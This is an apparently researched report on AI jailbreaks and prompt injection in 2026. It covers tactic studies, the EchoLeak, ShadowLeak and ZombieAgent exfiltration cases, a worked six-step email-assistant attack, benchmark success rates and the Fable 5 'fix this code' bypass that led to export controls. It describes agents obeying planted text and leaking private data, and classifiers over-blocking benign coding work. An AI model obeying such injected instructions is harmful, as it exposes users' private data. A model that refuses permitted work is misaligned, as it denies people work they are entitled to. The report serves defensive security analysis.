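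GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. For example, users put a content warning in front of the request or disguised it as humour. The average prompt combined about six tactics, compared with about two in three public datasets for safety training. The researchers concluded that these datasets did not contain enough realistic attacks. They also found many more kinds of tactic in the conversations than in the datasets, partly because they examined only 500 prompts from each dataset.

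No one had told the users in these conversations to attack the models, but someone who combines six tactics in one message is probably trying to get past the safeguards. Some users may have pasted in a prompt from a forum, so the conversations are better evidence of how users attack than of who invented each method.

The tactics were still useful to testers. The researchers had a language model combine them into new attacks, which succeeded against GPT-4 for 79.9% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, an existing automated method. The new method's main advantage was that it was much better at finding several different attacks for the same request. The researchers also used the tactics to build a public training set of 262,000 examples. It includes harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so that models learn not to refuse them.

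The comparison with existing training data covered only public datasets. The leading developers keep theirs secret and may already have known many of these tactics. No study has counted the weaknesses that developers found and fixed before users could encounter them, so nobody can work out what share of all weaknesses users find.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

Users can sometimes reuse an old jailbreak on a newer model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that had been shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged, with a 100% success rate in every area they tested, including chemical and biological weapons and hacking.

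The jailbreak is written as if the model were in a developer's test mode without restrictions. According to Shen and colleagues, users were already sharing "developer mode" prompts in February 2023, so the basic idea was more than three years old. Struppek and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about 15 minutes. They also developed two attacks of their own, which took longer (45 and 150 minutes) and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

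The open weights do not fully explain this result, because Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier to block a widely known prompt.

Known jailbreak methods also worked on other companies' products. 0DIN found this with Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI found it with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok and Gemini were less well protected, and a user who finds the right material online may need little skill to jailbreak them.

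The claim that ordinary users find many of the weaknesses is much harder to support for the best-protected systems. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a casual user would be unlikely to find one by similar means. Casual users may still find narrow jailbreaks, especially on subjects that developers guard less closely. In a talk in December 2025, Davies said that UK AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Hobbyists still claim successes against the strongest models, as Pliny did with Fable 5, but outsiders cannot check a technique that its discoverer withholds.

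### Misuse by armed groups and criminals

In July and August 2026, several news outlets reported that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, was using AI chatbots to plan attacks and build bombs. The reports are based on one study, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, identifies as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* by Antonia Juelich. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it. Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the group in north-east Nigeria in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

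The former members said that both of the group's main factions used AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and described using them to design explosives, identify captured equipment and review attacks afterwards. In one case, fighters asked how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles to break into fortified bases. HSToday notes that these accounts contradict the common view that jihadist groups are slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda.

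The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State (ISIS) has offered training in jailbreaks since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders how to get past safety filters. Both factions then set up their own AI units. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that foreign operatives trained members on laptops with software that encrypted data and hid their location. Former fighters described disguising their requests as legitimate projects, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (2026). Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues disguised their intentions in much the same way.

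The interviews are good evidence that armed groups teach their members to get around safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much the jailbreaks contributed. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and only the AI companies have the conversations that could confirm their accounts. Some requests may not have needed a jailbreak, because a chatbot might explain how to maintain a firearm or jump a ditch on a motorcycle to anyone who didn't mention an attack. The interviews also can't show whether any particular attack would have failed without AI.

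Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. This is evidence of intent, not of an attempt, but it suggests that some people would use a universal jailbreak in those areas.

There is less public evidence about ordinary criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but their essay gives no details of what the criminals did or which model they used. Other reports often don't distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary use. Yu and colleagues based their fake news task on the 2023 arrest of a man in China for allegedly using ChatGPT to write false news stories, but the arrest doesn't show that he had to bypass any safeguards. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public language models. Customers of such a service can benefit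 from a jailbreak without seeing the prompt, so a count of people who share jailbreak prompts would not include them.

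## Prompt injection found in live products

Indirect prompt injection mainly affects products, because a planted instruction can do little until a company connects the model to a mailbox, files, a browser or a payment system. Since 2025, security researchers have found this weakness in widely used products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

### What a test of the model leaves out

In 2023 a visitor to a car dealership's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar. The visitor had told the bot that it was a helpful assistant that always agreed, as Collard (2026) recounts in *Beware the poisoned prompt*. A model that follows such an instruction does no harm in a private chat, but it became a problem here because the dealership was using the model to represent its business.

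According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic says browsers add to the risk because any web page, advertisement or script can carry an instruction, and an agent that obeys it can fill in forms or download files.

Developers test their models with simulated mailboxes and tools, but a simulation usually lacks the finished product's email filter, permission settings and display code, which can make the product safer or less safe than the model alone. Some attacks do not require the model to obey a planted instruction. In August 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as prompt injection. He then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model had never followed any instruction from the malicious website, and that the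 attack exploited the agent's working environment. A test that only counts how often a model obeys planted text would miss such a weakness.

### An attack on a fictional email assistant

Suppose Nina works for an engineering firm. Her email assistant can read her mailbox and the firm's shared files, and an attacker wants to know how much the firm is bidding for a contract. The attack has six steps, and a defence could stop it at any of them.

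1. The attacker sends Nina a newsletter with hidden white text on a white background. The text tells any assistant reading it to find the bid and put the price into the web address of an image. An incoming filter could recognise the text and quarantine the email.
2. Nina asks for a summary of her unread mail, and the assistant fetches the newsletter along with everything else. The product could leave out emails from strangers.
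3. The model treats the hidden text as a request from Nina. Better training could make it ignore the text.
4. The assistant searches the shared files for the bid. A permission rule could prevent this, since summarising email doesn't require those files, or the product could ask Nina to approve the search.
5. The assistant writes a normal summary and adds the image, with the price in its address. An outgoing filter could remove images and links that point to unknown websites.
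6. Nina's email program tries to load the image and thereby sends the price to the attacker's server. A network rule could block every site that the firm has not approved.

Nina sees at most a broken image. The firm's logs might reveal the leak later, but they can't get the price back.

Unlike the incoming filter and the model's training, the permission rule and the network rule work even if the attack goes undetected. But they also make the assistant less useful, because Nina may sometimes want it to compare a stranger's email with the firm's files.

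### Why models obey planted text

A language model receives everything as a single stream of text that includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, web pages, emails and the model's own reasoning. Markers show where each part comes from. Developers train models to follow the user's requests but to treat emails and web pages only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why models fail to distinguish these sources. They took 313 harmful requests and added fake reasoning to each one, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. Six OpenAI models that refused almost all such requests, even with standard jailbreaks, complied with the altered versions about 60% of the time on average. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that the model could help because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked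 nearly as well as plausible ones.

The researchers then had another language model reword the fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's style. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models had apparently accepted the original text because it resembled their own reasoning, even though it was marked as coming from outside.

Most attacks on email assistants imitate the user instead of the model's reasoning. Users have no uniform style that a researcher could remove, so Ye and colleagues studied these attacks through the models' internal activity. They placed identical passages of web text between the markers for different sources and trained a simple classifier to identify the markers from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked real user messages as tool output,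 the category that covers web pages and emails. In four models, the classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from the user.

This measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and introduced the command in 212 ways. Some introductions stated that the next text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command looked least like user text to the model, and 70% of the time when it looked most like it.

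Ye and colleagues argue that today's models mostly resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, which leaves them open to new wordings. A model that becomes suspicious of every request to upload a file will also refuse some that came from the user. A complete fix would need models that keep track of where text comes from, however it sounds, but Ye and colleagues leave open how to build them. OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

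The study is strong evidence that style affects what models obey, but weaker evidence about the best-defended products. The researchers looked inside only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be better at telling sources apart. Until somebody shows that they are, companies have good reason to design products assuming that some injections will get through.

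### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security research group, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. The victim did not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past one safeguard after another, much as the attack on Nina did.

Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to the employee, with no mention of an AI assistant. Microsoft also removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing a link. The same format worked for images, which loaded automatically when the answer was displayed. The last safeguard allowed images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch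 content from any other address on request, so it passed the stolen data on to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim had little chance of noticing.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the attack was designed so that the victim wouldn't notice it.

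No test of the language model alone could have found the whole attack, since the link filter, the image loading and the list of approved addresses were all outside the model. Testers who checked each safeguard separately might well have passed them all. Microsoft could have found the attack by setting up a fictional company with a complete copy of the product, recording all outgoing traffic and giving skilled attackers enough time. Aim Labs found it without inside access, and the general threat was already known, since researchers had shown in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could take over a chatbot.

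### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

The security company Radware found a similar flaw in ChatGPT and then a way around the repair. In the first attack, ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by prohibiting ChatGPT from changing web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes the second attack, ZombieAgent, in which the email supplied a separate address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order, without changing any. A test of the repair could have caught this if the testers had been free to try other methods of sending data out.

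Attackers could use calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini reveal a user's private meetings. An instruction placed in an invitation did nothing until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many companies' configurations, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). A test with made-up calendars would probably have revealed this weakness. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which an invitation let attackers locate a victim and switch on a boiler, so testers had a public example to start from.

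The consumer version of Microsoft Copilot had a simpler flaw that let an attacker put instructions into a genuine Microsoft link, which Copilot carried out when the victim clicked it. A safeguard against data leaks checked only the first request, so the attacker could get around it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. A tester who repeated a blocked request would have noticed this gap. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack could continue after the victim had closed the chat. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, did not have this flaw, so test results for one version are weak evidence about the security of the other.

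Some weaknesses appear only when two customers use a product at once. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that are supposed to keep each account's work separate. Check Point Research found that containers from different accounts could exchange data through an internal service for installing software. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, an attacker could leave instructions in that service and collect the victim's emails from it. The attacker still had to get the victim to use a prepared prompt or shared conversation that sent the agent to those instructions. Testers could have found this path only by using at least two accounts.

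Browser agents are harder to test thoroughly because they can visit any website. In 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found prompt injections that worked on Perplexity's AI browser Comet. Willison reports that a few months later Brave found another kind, with instructions hidden in screenshots where a person could not see them. Brave found such weaknesses in other AI browsers too. Perplexity could have caught both kinds with test pages and dummy accounts, but only if its testers had thought to try images as well as text.

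Companies may also disagree with researchers about whether a weakness needs fixing. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni planted an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a business software platform. The agent that read the ticket enlisted other agents, which could look up customer records and send emails. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company warned customers and updated its documentation, but left the feature on by default. A controlled test would have shown the same behaviour, but would not have led to a fix if the company considered it acceptable.

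| Product | Finder | Report and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Aim Labs | Private report in January 2025, fix in May (90 to 150 days) |
| ChatGPT with connected apps (ZombieAgent) | Radware | Report through a bug bounty platform in September 2025, fix in mid-December (about 75 to 105 days) |
| Gemini with Google Calendar | Miggo Security | Private report, fix before publication in January 2026 |
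| Consumer Copilot (Reprompt) | Varonis | Private report, fix before publication in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT's code containers | Check Point Research | Private report, path closed before publication in 2026 |
| Comet | Brave | Published findings in 2025, with further injections a few months later |
| ServiceNow's agents | AppOmni | Private report, new documentation but no change to the default |

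The published accounts of these cases describe demonstrations by researchers and name no victims. They don't rule out earlier attacks by criminals, who would have had no reason to report them. A victim's employer could also have missed an attack like ShadowLeak, because the data left from OpenAI's own servers, where the employer could not see it.

The two fixes with known dates took months, whereas OpenAI fixed the flaw that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The published accounts don't explain the difference. Repairs that involve several parts of a product may take longer, and companies may respond faster to a government.

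Professionals found every weakness in the table. Ordinary users discovered many early jailbreaks, but they have little chance of finding an indirect injection, because they would have to plant the instruction themselves or notice an attack designed to be invisible. Most of these professionals sell security products or compete with the affected company, which gives them a reason to publicise weaknesses. The published cases therefore probably over-represent dramatic attacks on famous products.

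### How often attacks succeed now

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, all of which worked on several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with a single attempt and in 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 4.8% of cases and against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, in 9.2%. For most other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

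Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Claude had no obvious advantage in safeguards, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's ordinary classifiers but without its special protection against prompt injection. The public versions of other companies' models may have included such protection. In 23% of the runs with Fable 5.1, a classifier passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded about as often in those runs as in the rest.

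Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. In July, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. By September, the rate for Opus 5 had more than doubled, but Gray Swan had updated the benchmark in the meantime, and Anthropic's report that month included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

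Success rates also vary with what the agent is doing. Against Fable 5.1, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% of the time in programming tasks and never when it used other tools. More attempts can widen this difference. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, all failed in a programming environment, but in a graphical interface attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

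Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security, and it also tests its models against attackers who adapt. Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI had reported a single score from known attacks on connected services, while Google had published no prompt injection results. OpenAI later released more detailed results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

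The software around a model can greatly reduce the success rate of prompt injections. Without product safeguards, injections succeeded against Opus 5 in a browser 3.7% of the time. The Decoder reports that the rate fell to zero across 129 scenarios when Anthropic switched on Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 can't assume it would get the same result, which also depends on Anthropic's software.

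Tests of workplace agents have given much worse results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as business agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, is a commercial AI safety company that benefits from attention to such failures. The scenarios and scoring differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A business choosing an agent would learn more from testing its own configuration than from either set of results.

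Even a very low success rate can matter when an attacker sends the same email to many people. Assistants built on the same model tend to react alike, so although most malicious emails would fail everywhere, a few might succeed in many inboxes. An attacker can look for one of those few by subscribing to the product and testing emails on a private account first.

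## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Professional researchers also found the jailbreak with the largest political consequences so far, which led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Anthropic and the government agreed that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but disagreed about how much that mattered.

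### Testing and launch

Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the less protected version of the same model, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The public version's safety therefore depended on its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards.

Anthropic's teams and outside testers, including the US and UK governments, found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. At launch, it also warned that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that narrow jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry.

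The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official complained to Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the risk.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described its safety filters as "almost certainly stricter" than any other leading model's. A well-known hobbyist called Pliny soon claimed to have jailbroken it, though the government acted on a different finding. Anthropic replied that Pliny's was not a real jailbreak. The attempt had not defeated the classifiers, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a summary of SecurityWeek's report.

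### From Amazon to the White House

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after the launch and found a way around the safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those of other companies.

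At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear what they had found. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they too had found a workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

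The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

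At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, because US export rules treat such access as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

### What Amazon's researchers found

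The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling reports of software flaws. Anthropic had sent her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and few other outsiders could check what she wrote.

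Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and a model from Anthropic's Opus series to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but it complied when asked to "fix this code". After several more steps, partly by hand, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

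An attacker can find a flaw in a program by looking at how a model repaired it. For example, if the model changes three lines of a program that checks passwords, the attacker can compare the two versions and see where the original was weak. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi describes this possibility but thinks it helps an attacker little, because the attacker still has to work out how to exploit the flaw.

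The test scripts caused more concern. A script that checks a repair has to try to trigger the flaw, so it can also show how to attack an unrepaired copy of the program. Security specialists call this a proof of concept. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of flaws during Amazon's tests and wrote exploit code for one of them.

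Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, agreed that a proof of concept can give attackers a blueprint, but said that defenders use it to understand what they must protect. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

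### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic placed the bypass inside what it calls the safety margin. Its classifiers are meant to distinguish four kinds of request related to hacking, which Anthropic described after the model's return:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find.
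- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing simple or already identified flaws.

Anthropic wants to block the first two kinds and would prefer to allow most of the rest. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and these make up the safety margin. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model, and it included a large share of the low-risk dual uses.

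In Anthropic's view, the researchers had regained access to something it had blocked only as a precaution. To support this, the company gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

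These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the flaws were already known, planted or, by Anthropic's own description, relatively simple, so less capable models could be expected to do well on them. The tests do not show what Fable 5 would have found if somebody had asked it to "fix" code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model could detect. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report.

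The exploit demonstration is also harder to place within the margin than the repairs are, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic's answer depends on the comparison with other models, because an exploit that all of them can write adds little to the danger.

### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the clearest statement on the record at a House committee hearing in July. When a member asked him about reports of Jassy's call, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and that the law did not require one. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that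 Kessler based the restrictions on national security and presented them as a step towards objective standards for such models.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts Sacks's explanation of why officials took a narrow bypass so seriously. He wrote that the bypass was serious because Anthropic itself had argued that governments should regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and the bypass went through the barrier between that weapon and a consumer product.

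Sacks's argument is also a reply to the point about weaker models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level of Mythos. If the bypass gave users Mythos's full abilities, it would not matter that GPT-5.5 could also repair simple flaws. Fox Business reported that the bypass did give users those abilities, but the public evidence suggests otherwise, since neither Moussouris nor Stamos described such access.

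A White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had also looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The government has not published its analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA confirmed only that the bypass worked or also that it was dangerous.

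On 12 June, officials knew that a few ordinary words could get past a safeguard on one of the world's strongest hacking models, and they could not establish within hours what else those words might get the model to do. That was a reasonable case for a short pause, but a weaker one for an order that came without technical details, which left Anthropic little chance to show that the risk was small.

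The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The severity of the order is therefore poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

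### The defenders' objection

Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". She thought the researchers had got Fable 5 to help find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, which is what people who defend software do. She argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy to use but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed any risk from attackers who copied it.

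She also pointed to a precedent from 2013, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

On 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had 126 signatories when SC Media reported on it, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi offered similar help with reviewing code, so the restrictions took a tool from defenders without stopping attackers. They wanted rules based on scientific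 evidence and a fair, transparent process.

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals need from a model, but not an independent check of the paper's finding. Some people who work in security also criticized it. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the government's order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. He added that most defenders would still have no access to Mythos if the government gave way.

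### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked through the problem with several agencies. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that the company wanted to show it had already resolved the issue, but that CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes. It reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have held both opinions, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs closing.

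The main change was the retrained classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the remaining cases may reveal some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and began work on a shared severity scale and a programme for reporting jailbreaks.

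When Anthropic announced the fix, it did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so outsiders cannot weigh that increase against the 99% figure. Some of the requests the classifier wrongly flags are for work that Anthropic lists as benign.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She was wrong if she meant that no classifier could catch it, but she was right that catching it would have drawbacks for defenders. After the model's return, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that waste computing power and hold defenders back.

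The security benefit is also hard to see in Amazon's examples. Anyone who repeats them now gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws and write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's tests. The new classifier protects the public only if Fable 5 would have done more than Opus 4.8 on harder code.

Anthropic can make the margin smaller again as its classifiers improve. It has since done this for biology, and reports that Fable 5 now blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than at launch. Biology has separate classifiers, so that change does not help programmers.

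### Why the earlier testing had not settled the question

Amazon's finding was consistent with the pre-release test results. The testers had reported finding no universal jailbreak, and the bypass Amazon found was narrow. Thousands of hours spent looking for broad bypasses reveal little about how many narrow ones remain. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the testers asked Fable 5 to fix insecure code. If they did, they may have considered its help acceptable.

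Testers could have checked for this kind of gap with little effort by rewriting requests that the classifiers block as ordinary programming tasks and comparing the answers. But even with a longer list of narrow bypasses, Anthropic would not have known which ones the government would consider dangerous enough to justify withdrawing a model, because the two sides had no agreed standard. UK AISI had already found a much broader weakness in GPT-5.5, a universal jailbreak for hacking, yet OpenAI kept that model on the market after updating its safeguards. Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model.

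The case also complicates the idea that the public finds what testers miss. Any programmer might type "Fix this code", so ordinary users probably got similar help from Fable 5 within hours of its release, but they would have had no reason to see it as a jailbreak. Amazon's professionals recognised it because they had first seen the model refuse to review the same code, and they compared its behaviour with that of other models.

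### What Anthropic knew before the order

It is still unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic "promptly", but give no date. Moussouris's account suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the order arrived, because she writes that nobody expected export controls when Anthropic asked for her opinion. Anthropic's statement on the evening of 12 June also mentions a report that it had reviewed and believed was the basis for the order.

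Only three days passed between the launch and the order, so it matters when Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. The officials' charge that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously is much stronger if Amazon told it on the first day, because Anthropic then had time to assess the bypass and start on a fix before officials called. It had almost no time if Amazon told it only around the time of Jassy's conversations.

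Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a mid-June PBS interview with Sy and Hudgins that officials had released little about what had alarmed Amazon's researchers. Most of what the public knows about the researchers' paper comes from Anthropic, whose model they jailbroke, and from the expert Anthropic consulted.

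## Publishing a flaw or reporting it privately

Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5 privately. Anyone who finds a weakness in an AI system has to decide whether to do the same. The finder can publish the weakness at once, publish it after an embargo, disclose that it exists but withhold the method, or stay silent. Security specialists have long debated these options for ordinary software, where researchers have measured some of the consequences.

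### The case for each choice

The main argument for publishing at once is that people can protect themselves only against weaknesses they know about. A firm that learns that its email assistant leaks files can disconnect it the same day. Publicity also pressures the developer to fix the flaw. The argument is strongest when attackers already know about the flaw, because secrecy then keeps only the defenders uninformed. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a mailing list for open-source security, doubted that an embargo has any benefit for a flaw found with an automated tool. Someone else can run the same tool and find the same flaw. If that person is a criminal, attacks begin while the software's maintainers are still working to keep the secret.

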